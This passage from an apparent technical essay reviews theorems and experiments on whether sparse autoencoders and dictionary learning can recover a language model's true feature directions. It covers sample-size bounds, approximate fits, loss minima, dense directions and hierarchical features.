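Hierarchies like this are common in language. If networks represent them with a separate direction at each level, sparsity will probably leave many of the more specific directions undetermined, however much data we have.

### Approximate fits

Everything so far assumes that both dictionaries reproduce the data exactly. Garfinkle and Hillar's main achievement was to allow errors. If the rival reproduces every vector Aa to within ε, and ε is small enough, then each true atom is within C₁ε of some rival atom, after rescaling. The constant C₁ depends on the true dictionary, the supports and the coefficients. The codes also match to within an error proportional to ε.

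With k = 1, if the data contain the atom dᵢ with strength cᵢ, the rival dictionary has an atom within ε/|cᵢ| of dᵢ. The data therefore fix a feature's direction more precisely when the feature is more strongly active.

The limit on ε is necessary too. Take two atoms of length 1 at right angles, each active on its own with strength 1. A single atom halfway between them reproduces both with an error of about 0.71, so if we tolerate errors that large, we can't tell that there were two features. When the atoms are closer together, this happens at a smaller error. The GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 atoms leaves an error of about 26% of a typical vector's length. At that tolerance, one atom could replace two that are 30° apart.

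Atoms are harder to recover from mixtures, because each contributes only a small part of the vector. If 65 atoms at right angles are equally active, each supplies about 1.5% of the squared length. The SAE leaves 7% of the variance unexplained, so it could miss four of the 65 completely. No theorem could guarantee the recovery of atoms when a dictionary can fit the data this well without them, though atoms that are strong on other inputs might still be recoverable.

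For k above 1, it's hard to know how large C₁ is, because computing it takes an exponential number of steps in general. In *A Tale of Two Dictionary Learning Problems*, Garfinkle (2020) reports that a reviewer raised this concern. He responds with simulations on small random dictionaries with a third more atoms than dimensions, where one of the main ingredients of C₁ seemed to stay reasonable. These dictionaries are far less overcomplete than an SAE with over 30 times as many atoms as dimensions. Garfinkle concedes that the theorems leave people who apply dictionary learning "justified only in principle".

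### Rivals with more atoms

Hillar and Sommer's theorem compares dictionaries of the same size. The objector's preferred dictionaries are all larger, so we should expect the most difficulty with those.

Garfinkle and Hillar allow the rival m′ atoms, with m′ different from m. If the data contain enough vectors on each support, no rival can have fewer atoms than the true dictionary, and a slightly larger one must contain, up to the error, at least

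m − (r − 1)(m′ − m)

of the true atoms, as long as this number is positive.

The coloured shapes show where the formula comes from. Their four planes each need two rival atoms, so there are eight places to fill. Any two of the planes meet either along the line of a true atom or only at the origin, so a true atom fills two places and any other atom fills at most one. A rival with five atoms can therefore fill all eight places only if at least three of them are true atoms. With six atoms it needs at least two, and with seven at least one. With eight it needs none, because we can choose any two directions in each plane. Each vector then still has at most two active atoms and the fit is still exact, even if no atom represents a colour or a shape.

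So doubling the number of atoms is enough to lose all four features. Losing features is harder when the atoms occur in more varied combinations. When all ten pairs of the five atoms in four dimensions occur, each true atom lies in four planes, and a similar count shows that a rival needs at least eight atoms to leave out any true atom and at least 20 to leave out all five. But a few extra atoms can be enough to defeat the general guarantee. For 4,096 atoms that occur only in runs of 40 around a circle, r is 40, so each extra atom in the rival reduces the number of true atoms guaranteed to appear in it by 39. Once the rival has 106 extra atoms, an increase of less than 3%, the guarantee no longer covers any true atom.

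Every such guarantee must fail if a rival dictionary can be large enough, because it can then have k arbitrary atoms for each support that occurs, or one atom for each vector. Garfinkle and Hillar say that the dictionary's size needs some upper limit to avoid trivial solutions like one atom per vector.

Nobody knows how many features a network has, but one way to limit the dictionary's size is to prefer the smallest dictionary that fits the data. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) takes this approach. It proves that the minimal set of features can be identified even when their number is unknown, provided that the coefficients are nonnegative, the atoms don't overlap much, and some other conditions hold. Garfinkle and Hillar's result supports the same rule, since no smaller dictionary can fit their data.

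But the smallest dictionary depends on k. If we allow n active atoms, any n linearly independent atoms reproduce every vector. We can also fix the dictionary's size and ask for the fewest active atoms on average, rather than limiting each vector. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that this also determines the dictionary, given more data. It takes 39 vectors instead of seven for each of the four coloured shapes. In that case, merging can't lower the average without adding atoms. So either size or sparsity can select the dictionary once the other is fixed. Their theorems don't determine how to trade one against the other, and a researcher who wants to choose both needs something like description length.

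SAEs usually penalise the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead of minimising the number of active atoms, and Garfinkle proves only the simplest case for this penalty, k = 1. If each data vector lies along a single true atom and all atoms have length 1, the absolute values of a code's coefficients can't add up to less than the vector's length, and they reach that minimum only if the code uses one atom in the right direction. The thesis leaves open whether there are practical conditions for larger k.

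### What does a successful fit add?

One could object that these theorems beg the question, because they assume that a sparse dictionary generated the data, and we wanted to know whether that is true of activations. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) similarly describes much of the identifiability literature, including Hillar and Sommer's work, as assuming a particular process that generated the data and then giving conditions for recovering the true factors.

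The theorem doesn't need the assumption that A generated the data. The proof uses only the fact that A reproduces them with sparse codes, which a successful fit establishes. So we can fit a dictionary first and use it as A. If the fit is exact, the dictionary's spark is greater than 2k and the codes are varied enough, then any dictionary with the same m and k that fits the data is the same as ours. Garfinkle and Hillar point out that this gives a way to check whether a proposed solution is unique, although the check isn't efficient in general.

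A successful fit therefore adds the premise that the objector accused the theorem of assuming, and that premise could have been false. With five atoms in four dimensions and two active at a time, no dictionary fits eight or more random vectors. But if 30 vectors come from five generic atoms, with random strengths and three vectors for each pair of atoms, exactly one dictionary of this size fits them. The objection that we can always find a sparse decomposition, and usually many, is therefore wrong on both counts once we fix m and k.

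That reply depends heavily on the dictionary being small. A dictionary that memorises the data, with one atom per vector, also passes the uniqueness test. If no two vectors are parallel, it meets every requirement of the proof for k = 1, since each atom appears once in the data. The theorem then shows that this is the only dictionary with N atoms and one active at a time, which is true but uninteresting. Uniqueness answers the triviality objection only when the fit itself is surprising, with N far larger than m and a lower error than could be achieved on matched noise.

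Zero reconstruction error on a data set doesn't guarantee that an SAE's features are unique. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reports that when an SAE keeps only the k largest coefficients and has exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error, a "round-trip" condition holds, the spark is greater than 2k, and the learned features are unique. This can't be right if zero error means zero error on a data set. The 4,950 pair atoms, with two active at a time, exactly reproduce the layer with 100 on-off features, but their spark is 4, which isn't greater than 2k. The inference needs the encoder to recover every possible k-sparse code, including combinations that never occur in the data. Even then, a large spark makes only the codes unique for that dictionary, and the codes must also vary to fix the atoms.

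A researcher whose SAE fits well still has to check the spark condition and the variety of the codes. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can return a reconstruction even when the features violate the assumptions behind the SAE. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet the conditions for unique codes.

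## Can the right directions be found from a realistic amount of data?

The uniqueness theorems require about 10⁹⁸ vectors when there are 4,096 atoms and 40 are active at a time, but far fewer are enough if the codes are random. In a million random codes of this size, the same set of 40 atoms will almost certainly never occur twice, but each atom occurs about 9,800 times and each pair about 93 times, which is plenty of data for a method that relies on single atoms or pairs.

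Even when only one dictionary fits the data, a practical algorithm may not find it. Uniqueness and recovery by a practical algorithm need separate theorems, which can give very different limits.

### Square dictionaries

*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) studied both problems for square dictionaries, which have n linearly independent atoms in n dimensions. In its model, each atom is active independently with probability θ and has a random strength that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The paper proved that on the order of n log n vectors determine the dictionary with high probability, as long as θ is at least 1/n and below some constant. For n = 768, n log n is about 5,100. The theorem's bound is this number times an unspecified constant, but the combinatorial count the paper aimed to improve on, (k + 1)·C(n, k), is about 5 × 10⁶⁸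 for k = 40.

The proof arranges the codes in a table with one column for each vector and one row for each atom, so that each row lists one feature's strength across the whole data set. Because the dictionary is square and invertible, every row is a weighted sum of the n rows of the data table, and so is every row of a rival dictionary's codes. Adding two features' rows produces a row with more nonzero entries, since the features are rarely active on the same inputs. If each is active on 5% of inputs, their sum is active on about 9.75%. The true rows are therefore the sparsest ones available. If no atom in a rival dictionary is active more often than the most active atom in the true dictionary, the rival's rows must be the same as the true ones, up to order and scale.

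Their algorithm, ER-SpUD, searches for these sparse rows. It takes one data vector and, among the weighted sums of the data's rows that equal 1 on that vector, finds the one with the smallest total absolute value over the data set. This sum is usually the row of the feature that is strongest on that vector. Repeating the search for many vectors gives a pool of candidates, from which the algorithm keeps the n sparsest that are linearly independent. Each search is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently.

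Spielman and colleagues proved that the algorithm works with on the order of n² log² n vectors if at most about √n atoms are active in each vector. For n = 768, that means about 26 million vectors, again times an unknown constant, with at most about 28 active atoms in each. Adamczak (2016) showed in *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* that a version of the algorithm needs only on the order of n log n vectors, which is the best possible up to a constant.

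More data doesn't remove the limit on active atoms. Once their number exceeds a certain multiple of √(n log n), a dense mixture of many rows has a smaller total absolute value than any single row, so the search very probably fails, as Spielman and colleagues proved. The uniqueness theorem still applies well beyond that point, because it allows a constant fraction of all the atoms to be active. Between these two limits, the data have exactly one right answer, but this algorithm very probably misses it.

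None of this applies directly to superposition. The data table has only n rows, so their weighted sums span at most n dimensions. When there are m > n features, most of the features' rows lie outside that space, so no linear decoder can recover all the features without error.

### More atoms than dimensions

*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) gives an algorithm for the overcomplete case that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem. The number of vectors it reads is therefore polynomial too. Without noise, both grow only with the logarithm of the accuracy we ask for, so extra precision takes little additional time or data.

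The algorithm assumes random codes and a dictionary with low mutual coherence μ. In the notation used here, the number of active atoms can be at most

k ≤ c · min(1/(μ log n), m^(1/2 − η)),

where c is an unspecified constant and η is any positive number. Apart from the logarithm, the first limit resembles the coherence condition for a unique code in a known dictionary, so not knowing the dictionary costs surprisingly little. But that condition was already too strict for SAEs. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, 1/(μ log n) is about 4.6 at the lowest possible coherence and 0.8 at a coherence typical of random atoms. Unless c is large, the theorem doesn't cover 40 active atoms.

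Later algorithms allow many more active features per sample. *More algorithms for provable dictionary learning* (Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2014) allows up to n divided by a power of log n for dictionaries whose features are "individually recoverable", but the running time grows faster than any polynomial. *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (Novikov and White, 2022) gives a polynomial-time method that lets the number of active features grow almost linearly with n, for overcomplete dictionaries with the restricted isometry property. With high probability, this method recovers the support and signs of every code exactly, and with enough data it can then estimate the atoms to any desired accuracy.

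So having more atoms than dimensions isn't a fundamental obstacle to finding them efficiently, even when many are active at once. Assuming that the codes are random is a much bigger assumption. It fails if "spaniel" never occurs without "dog", or if two features always occur together, and we saw that even unlimited data of this kind may not determine the directions.

### What minimises the loss?

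SAEs are trained by gradient descent on a loss, not by these algorithms, so it matters whether the true dictionary is a minimum of that loss.

In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) studied minimizing the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients, with atoms of length 1 and an exact fit. The problem isn't convex, so gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, a dictionary that no small change improves. They asked when the true dictionary is a local minimum. For a square dictionary whose coefficients are independently nonzero with probability θ and Gaussian when nonzero, on the order of m log m vectors are enough, provided the atoms don't overlap too much. Specifically, the vector of each atom's cosines with all the other atoms must have length less than about 1 − θ.

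This guarantees success only if training starts close enough to the true dictionary. In their two-dimensional experiments, the only local minima for typical data were the true dictionary and versions of it with atoms reordered or signs flipped, but they couldn't prove this in general. They also left the noisy and overcomplete cases open. Their overlap condition can't hold unchanged in the overcomplete case, because it requires every atom's overlap to be below 1. By the argument behind the Welch bound, at least one of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions must have an overlap of 2.08 or more.

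*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) adapts the same kind of analysis to nonnegative codes and inexact fits. It assumes nothing about how the data arose, so it also covers features that aren't independent. It derives a condition that every local minimum must satisfy. For two features, suppose the first one's strengths are shifted so that their average is zero, then rescaled so that the lowest is −1. Minus the cosine between the two atoms must then lie within the range of these rescaled strengths when the second feature is off.

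Independent sparse features satisfy this at any angle, but "spaniel" and "dog" don't. Whenever "dog" is off, "spaniel" is off too, so its rescaled strength is always −1. The cosine would then have to be 1, making the two atoms identical. So a dictionary with separate atoms for "spaniel" and "dog", both active on every spaniel, is never a local minimum, even with unlimited data. Training can always lower the loss by tilting the "spaniel" atom towards "dog" and using less of the "dog" atom. If a network represents the hierarchy with separate directions, an SAE that minimises its loss perfectly will learn the wrong directions.

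Dorrell also worked out that, in the limit of a very wide dictionary, every direction in the data gets its own atom. This is the same dictionary the objector built by memorising the data.

An SAE is further restricted because its encoder must compute the code in one step. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified SAE whose encoder matrix is the transpose of its dictionary, with no offsets and no sparsity penalty. They assumed that the true features are independent and nonnegative, and that each is zero with probability S. If the atoms that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the true dictionary minimises the loss, but the codes can still be wrong. For example, if the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2).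 The SAE returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0), which understates the second feature's strength and omits the third feature.

Cui and colleagues present this as a failure of SAEs, but I don't think the encoder causes it. Strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same activation vector as the other case, so the SAE's input doesn't contain the information any decoder would need to tell the two apart.

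One theorem guarantees full recovery as the sparsity S approaches 1, when almost every input has at most one active feature. If the SAE has as many atoms as there are features, the true dictionary is also the only minimum. The theorem doesn't cover inputs with 40 features active at once, and it requires that no two atoms have a positive dot product. At most 2n such directions fit in n dimensions, so the theorem can't apply to more than 1,536 features in 768 dimensions.

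### Two theorems about trained SAEs

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves two theorems about whether separately trained SAEs should agree. The first is that agreement on the dictionary isn't enough. There is a dictionary such that, for any continuous encoder with at most k active atoms, another such encoder reconstructs equally well but activates different atoms on some inputs. (This assumes that the data make some use of the atoms that cause the problem.)

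The construction relies on the same ambiguity as the three atoms at 120° in a plane, but places every atom in a single k-dimensional subspace. With k = 40, such a dictionary could fit activations only if they all lay close to one 40-dimensional subspace. The theorem therefore shows that this failure is possible, but not that it happens in practice.

The second theorem gives conditions under which two SAEs with the same number of atoms must nearly agree on both the dictionary and the codes:

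- Approximate restricted isometry: each dictionary roughly preserves the lengths of codes on the union of any two supports that occur in the data.
- Varied supports: for every atom, some two supports have only that atom in common, and for every two atoms, there are two supports with no overlap that contain one each.
- Varied strengths: the strengths on each support fill a region with positive volume, which rules out on-off features.
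- Small errors: both SAEs reconstruct every input to within a small error ε.

Under a few technical conditions, such as bounded activations, the two dictionaries and their codes then agree except for order and sign, within error bounds that shrink to zero as ε does. Unlike ordinary restricted isometry, the first condition involves only supports that occur, so researchers can estimate from a sample how well it holds.

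The theorem's weak point is that ε must be extremely small. Formalising the original proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, revealed a gap. The proof needs varied strengths among vectors that share a support in both SAEs, but the original assumption guaranteed variety in only one. The repaired proof argues that the second SAE has only C(m, k) possible supports, so at least one of them must contain at least an equal share of the volume. The same pigeonhole argument made Hillar and Sommer's sample size so large, but here the huge number of supports shrinks the permitted error instead. For 4,096 atoms and k = 40, the formulas in the proof require ε to be less than 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰ of the length of the longest activation vector. As with the sample sizes, the true requirement may be far milder, but the theorem as proved covers only fits that are practically exact.

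### Synthetic data with known directions

The same paper's experiments are much more encouraging. Each data vector was a noiseless weighted sum of 40 atoms, with positive or negative weights, from a set of 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions. Each SAE trained on about 82 million vectors, in 40,000 batches of 2,048. To compare two training runs, the researchers paired atoms from one run with atoms from the other and averaged the absolute cosines. They also measured support overlap, the number of atoms active in both runs' codes divided by the number active in at least one.

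| SAE | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Support overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| With isometry penalty added | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 |
| With multistep encoder added | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

TopK is the standard variant that keeps the k largest coefficients. The multistep encoder improves its code over five rounds instead of computing it once. It's hard to see how two runs could agree on the wrong atoms with an error this close to zero, though it's possible in principle. So about 82 million vectors appear to be enough, where the combinatorial theorems call for 10⁹⁸.

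The comparison is a bit unfair to TopK, which can't use negative coefficients. TopK would need two opposite atoms for each true one, or 8,192, but it had only 4,096. The penalty that enforces approximate restricted isometry made no difference here, probably because random atoms already satisfy the condition fairly well. In a harder test with clustered atoms, the penalty raised the similarity from 0.804 to 0.843, and the multistep encoder raised it further, to 0.932. On activations from real models, the multistep encoder reduced the agreement between runs.

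The TopK result also shows that a poor fit isn't good evidence against superposition, because the SAE itself may be poor. These data consisted entirely of sparse features in superposition. The inputs had length 1, so an error of 0.447 means that a standard SAE captured about 55% of their squared length. That is barely above 54%, which is about the most that any dictionary of this size could capture of isotropic noise.

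*Stop Probing, Start Coding* tests the dictionary and the encoder separately. It uses synthetic features with strengths between 0 and 1, and mainly measures the correlation between the true and recovered strengths of matched features. Given the true dictionary, an iterative method called FISTA, which solves for each code from scratch, kept the correlation at 0.95 or above for up to 10,000 features. When the method also learned the dictionary, the correlation fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 features. The SAEs learned atoms that pointed in substantially wrong directions, so replacing their encoders with FISTA didn't help much.

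With 100 features in 47 dimensions, 10 of them active, classical dictionary learning reached a correlation of about 0.98 with only 1,000 vectors. By the earlier count of free numbers, a dictionary of this size could fit up to 124 generic vectors exactly, so 1,000 is quite close to the minimum. SAEs trained on the same data remained worse however many vectors they had, so a lack of data wasn't the problem here.

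A better encoder added after training can help when the atoms are already nearly correct, which may be why the two papers seem to disagree about whether the encoder matters. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, replacing the one-step encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit after training raised the support overlap from 0.487 to 0.914, but that SAE already had nearly correct atoms. Using a better encoder during training can also improve the atoms themselves, which a replacement after training can't do. None of this explains why classical dictionary learning failed at 5,000 features, with an average cosine of only about 0.25 to the true atoms, when the multistep SAE apparently succeeded at 4,096. The experiments differ in their training methods and their data, so we can't tell which difference was responsible.

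The true directions in real activations are unknown, so nobody can measure directly whether a method has found them. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* instead reports how well simple classifiers predict properties of a text from its codes. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, codes from classical dictionary learning gave 95.8% accuracy and TopK codes gave 94.6%. But classifiers that used the raw activations, without any dictionary, scored 95.6%, so high accuracy on this test doesn't require finding the right directions.

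### Why would features combine linearly?

Every result so far assumes that activations are sums of feature directions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) proposes to derive this assumption instead. Its programme has three steps. First, a theorem shows that a network trained to classify its inputs represents the variables behind the data up to a linear transformation. Second, sparse coding separates the individual variables. Third, because the true variables are unknown, researchers judge the result by how interpretable it is.

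If the first step worked, it would partly answer the objector, because the sparse decomposition would follow from how the world produces data and what the network learned to do, not just from finding a good fit. But Klindt and colleagues admit that the theorem they rely on assumes as many activation dimensions as variables, which excludes superposition. The theorem also places the variables on a sphere, where they are usually not sparse.

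Zhou and Klindt partly closed this gap in *Complete or Sparse* (October 2026). They assume that the probability of each label depends on weighted sums of the features, passed through a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Let r be the number of independent sums the labels depend on, so r is 500 if the labels depend on 4,096 features through only 500 such sums. They prove that when r is at most n, every network that minimises the classification loss represents those sums linearly in the part of its activations that affects the output, even if there are more features than dimensions.

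The network's dictionary then has the same spark as the matrix of weights in the sums, so sparse coding can recover up to k active features whenever that spark is greater than 2k. This is an advance on the 2025 programme because it derives both the linear map and the spark condition from properties of the task. Finding the dictionary is still a separate problem. In experiments that met the spark condition, a method fitted with access to the true features recovered them almost perfectly. Unsupervised dictionary learning reached a correlation of only about 0.86 when one feature was active, and did notably worse when more were.

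In this account, superposition comes from the task because the labels mix the features together, and the network has enough dimensions for every mixture that matters. The more common explanation is that a network needs more features than it has dimensions, which corresponds to r greater than n. For that case, Zhou and Klindt prove that the best representation is generically nonlinear. This would count against the superposition hypothesis if it also held for exactly sparse features, but the proof assumes that the features' values fill a solid region of space. With 4,096 features and at most 40 active, the possible codes form a finite collection of 40-dimensional slices, which have no volume in the 4,096-dimensional space. The proof therefore doesn't cover the case closest to the superposition hypothesis, which is still open.

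The theorems also cover only the layer that feeds the final softmax, but researchers often train SAEs on earlier layers. Both papers assume that the sparse variables exist. Zhou and Klindt call this the largest gap between their assumptions and real data, and "perhaps a philosophical question that no amount of data or theory will settle".

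## Do the activations of trained networks meet the conditions?

Researchers can check how closely a trained network's activations match the assumptions of the uniqueness theorems, although nobody can check directly whether sparse variables underlie those activations. None of the conditions holds fully. Some failures only mean that a known proof doesn't apply, while others leave an ambiguity that no amount of data would remove.

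### How much do SAEs leave unexplained?

The theorems require an exact or very nearly exact fit, and SAEs don't come close. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports results for Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 2 models. On a set of task prompts, the SAEs with about 16,000 atoms, 100 of them active, left between 6% (after the first layer) and 53% (after layer 22) of the variance unexplained.

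Even scores like these can overstate how well an SAE reconstructs activations. Many language models produce "massive activations", enormous values in a few dimensions on a few tokens, which can put nearly all of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 64 active atoms on the middle layers of ten models and measured the error outside that direction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across models, the share missed ranged from 12% to 33%. These SAEs had only four atoms per dimension and trained on five million tokens, so larger SAEs trained on more tokens should do better. The SAEs in the study still beat a baseline that describes each vector with 64 principal components, so the overcomplete dictionary helped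 somewhat.

This affects the earlier comparison between a GPT-2 SAE and noise. Delisle and Tan found that one direction holds 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer. An SAE could therefore explain 93% of the raw variance there by reconstructing that one direction, and beating the 79% limit for isotropic noise would mean very little. The comparison is only informative if the researcher removes that direction or rescales the activations first. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs rescale them, and on the rescaled activations the error outside the dominant direction is only 3% higher than the reported error.

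Bigger dictionaries would not remove the rest of the error, according to a formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs. The formula has one term that shrinks as atoms are added and another that depends only on k, the number of active atoms. With k at 32, it gives an unexplained share of about 36% for a million atoms, 30% for 16 million and 20% for an unlimited number. Raising k to 128 lowers that last figure only to 18%.

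The 20% error can't be a true minimum, because a large enough dictionary can make the error as small as we like. But we would expect an apparent minimum at practical dictionary sizes if part of each activation were dense. For noise spread evenly over 3,584 dimensions, with 60 active atoms, the limit from Fletcher and colleagues implies that making the dictionary 100 times larger would reduce the smallest possible error by only about 15%.

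Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used a linear map to predict each SAE's error vectors from the original activations. The prediction accounted for 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. They then measured how much of the activation the SAE and this prediction together left unexplained. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, this remainder stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed k, so larger dictionaries reduced only the linearly predictable part of the error. In one SAE with 16,000 atoms, the two parts of the error were about equal in size.

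The stubborn part also behaved less like a sum of missing atoms. A new SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its atoms were slightly less interpretable. Computing the codes with a better method than the SAE's encoder reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the stubborn part. None of these differences is large, and they don't show whether the stubborn part is noise, curved structure or something else, but they suggest that a good share of the error would remain even with more atoms of the same kind.

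When the fit is poor, the known uniqueness proofs don't apply, though this doesn't by itself create a second dictionary that fits equally well. A poor fit also limits how finely the data can separate one atom from another. For example, if we accept an error of 20% of the squared length, one atom could stand in for two features as much as 53° apart that are each active on their own.

### How sparse are the codes?

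The theorems take k as given, but in an SAE the experimenter chooses it, so "the activations are 50-sparse" describes a training setting rather than a measured property of the network. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for the Qwen models, uses 50 or 100 active atoms out of 32,000 to 128,000, in 2,048 to 5,120 dimensions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 80 and 160 for a closely related version of one of those models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) sets targets from 10 to 150 for Google's Gemma 3 models.

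The fit of the reconstructions doesn't help much with choosing k either. He et al. found that doubling k had only a limited effect on the variance explained, though it did help the model work normally when they replaced its activations with the reconstructions.

A true value of k should be easier to see than this. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) consider an exact dictionary with M atoms and nonnegative codes that use at most K of them. They assume that the dictionary satisfies a form of restricted isometry and that every set of K atoms occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that no dictionary of the same kind, however large, can then fit exactly with fewer than K active atoms, and that any dictionary with fewer than M atoms needs at least 2K active atoms on some inputs. This is stronger than the earlier theorems, which compared dictionaries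 at a fixed k. It implies that the smallest achievable error should first reach zero at k = K. Gao and colleagues' smooth formula shows no such drop, though a dense residue could hide one.

Some directions in real activations aren't sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied SAE atoms that are active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether these atoms were a training failure, they removed the subspace the atoms span from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense atoms. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary atoms didn't have this effect, so the density comes from the activations. Some of the dense atoms track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or context. This information is useful on every token, so there's no reason to expect it to be sparse.

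McDougall and colleagues show that a penalty on frequently active atoms can eliminate every atom active on more than 10% of tokens. But if the network's activations contain a dense direction, the SAE then has to spread it over rarer atoms or leave it in the reconstruction error, so the code looks sparser than the activations are.

If a direction d₀ is active on every input, with varying strength, the other atoms are no longer unique. None of them ever occurs without d₀, just as "spaniel" never occurs without "dog", so the data determine each one only up to adding a multiple of d₀. A direction that is active on 30% of tokens is much less of a problem, because the other atoms also occur without it.

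The dominant direction from massive activations causes a further problem. Call it v, and let u be any vector at right angles to it. Then

(v + u) + (v − u) = 2v,

so two atoms that each point only partly along v can reproduce it exactly, for any choice of u. A TopK SAE limits the number of active atoms but gains nothing by using fewer, so it has no reason to prefer one atom along v to two or sixty partly aligned ones. In three of the models, Delisle and Tan found that SAEs spent about 63 of their 64 active atoms on this direction when a token had massive activations. Penalising the sum of the coefficients breaks the tie. If v has length 1, u has length t and the atoms are rescaled to length 1, the coefficients needed to reproduce v add up to √(1 + t²) for the pair and 1 for the single aligned atom.

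Both problems have the same remedy. Delisle and Tan subtracted the dominant direction from the activations, trained the SAE on the rest, and then added the direction back. The error outside that direction fell by 0.8% to 33.9% in every model they tested. So researchers can isolate and remove the ambiguity that one dense direction creates in the atoms, as long as they know which direction it is. The larger the dense subspace, the less would be left to identify.

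### Do the atoms overlap?

By the simplest measure, trained dictionaries fail the coherence condition badly. Sun and colleagues found that dense atoms tend to come in nearly opposite pairs, one for each direction along a line. For each atom and its best partner, they multiplied the cosine between the two atoms by the cosine between their encoder weights. This product was above 0.9 for most dense atoms, so the cosine between the atoms must also exceed 0.9 in absolute value. With mutual coherence that high, a sparse code is guaranteed to be unique only when k = 1.

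This failure is fairly harmless, because we can replace each pair with a single atom whose coefficient can have either sign. But even with atoms spread out as evenly as possible, the coherence condition can't guarantee a unique decomposition with as many active atoms as SAEs use. For the Qwen SAEs with 32,768 atoms in 2,048 dimensions, the limit is 23 active atoms.

The overlap between ordinary atoms would be more informative. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, measured it by adding up each atom's cosines with its closest neighbours, which is less sensitive to a single pair with a high cosine than mutual coherence is. On images of handwritten digits, they compared ordinary SAEs with one whose encoder uses matching pursuit, a simpler version of orthogonal matching pursuit. Its atoms overlapped more than those of any ordinary SAE, and it fit the images better,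 but the atoms it used together on a given image overlapped less.

Costa and colleagues attribute this to the one-step encoder, which can't separate similar atoms and so pushes training towards nearly orthogonal ones. If that's right, low overlap in an ordinary SAE's dictionary is poor evidence that the network's own directions are nearly orthogonal, because the SAE would tend to produce low overlap even if they weren't. The encoder that performed better on digits also fit the activations of four large vision models better at the same sparsity.

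The toy networks of Prieto and colleagues give some reason to expect related concepts to have similar directions. In real language models, the true directions are unknown, so the cosines between them are too. Cosines between an SAE's atoms are only a substitute, and the SAE may have distorted them.

When coherence is high, the coherence-based proofs no longer apply, but the decomposition can still be unique. Uniqueness depends on whether atoms that are active together can nearly cancel or approximate one another, so two similar atoms that never occur together can be perfectly distinguishable in exact data. With errors, similar atoms become hard to separate. If two atoms have a cosine of 0.9, a single atom midway between them misses only 5% of the squared length when either is active alone, which is well below what SAEs already leave unexplained. At present levels of error, the data may therefore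 identify a group of similar atoms but not the individual atoms in it.

### Features that never occur alone

Varied supports are the condition that ordinary language most obviously breaks. "Spaniel" never occurs without "dog", which, as we saw, leaves the "spaniel" direction free to tilt, so the uniqueness proof fails where it relies on varied supports.

Suppose two features are active at a time, and the data contain "dog" with "grass", "dog" with "ball" and "dog" with "spaniel". Each pair fills a plane, and the first half of Hillar and Sommer's proof recovers these planes. The second half finds each feature's direction as the line where two planes meet, so "dog" lies where the "dog and grass" plane meets the "dog and ball" plane. It can't find "spaniel" this way because only one plane contains it. When more features are active at a time, every set of active features that includes "spaniel"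 still includes "dog", so the subspaces these sets span share at least a plane instead of just a line.

The data therefore determine the "dog" direction and the plane that contains "spaniel" and "dog", but not the "spaniel" direction. Peng and colleagues' theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it requires every set of K atoms to occur, including sets that contain "spaniel" but not "dog".

Tilting the "spaniel" atom changes the "dog" coefficient but leaves the "spaniel" coefficient the same on every input. So the data can determine which inputs activate the "spaniel" feature, and how strongly, even though they can't determine its direction. If two features always occur together, the data can't determine either their directions or their strengths.

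This may help explain some encouraging results. Peng and colleagues extended a separate theorem, about dictionaries with fewer atoms than features, to cover hierarchies. The extended theorem predicts that sufficiently large SAEs recover both general and specific features. The team tested this prediction on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms. At every level of three hierarchies (word prefixes, places and species), recovery was best at one of the two largest sizes. Some general features disappeared as SAE size increased and came back at still larger sizes.

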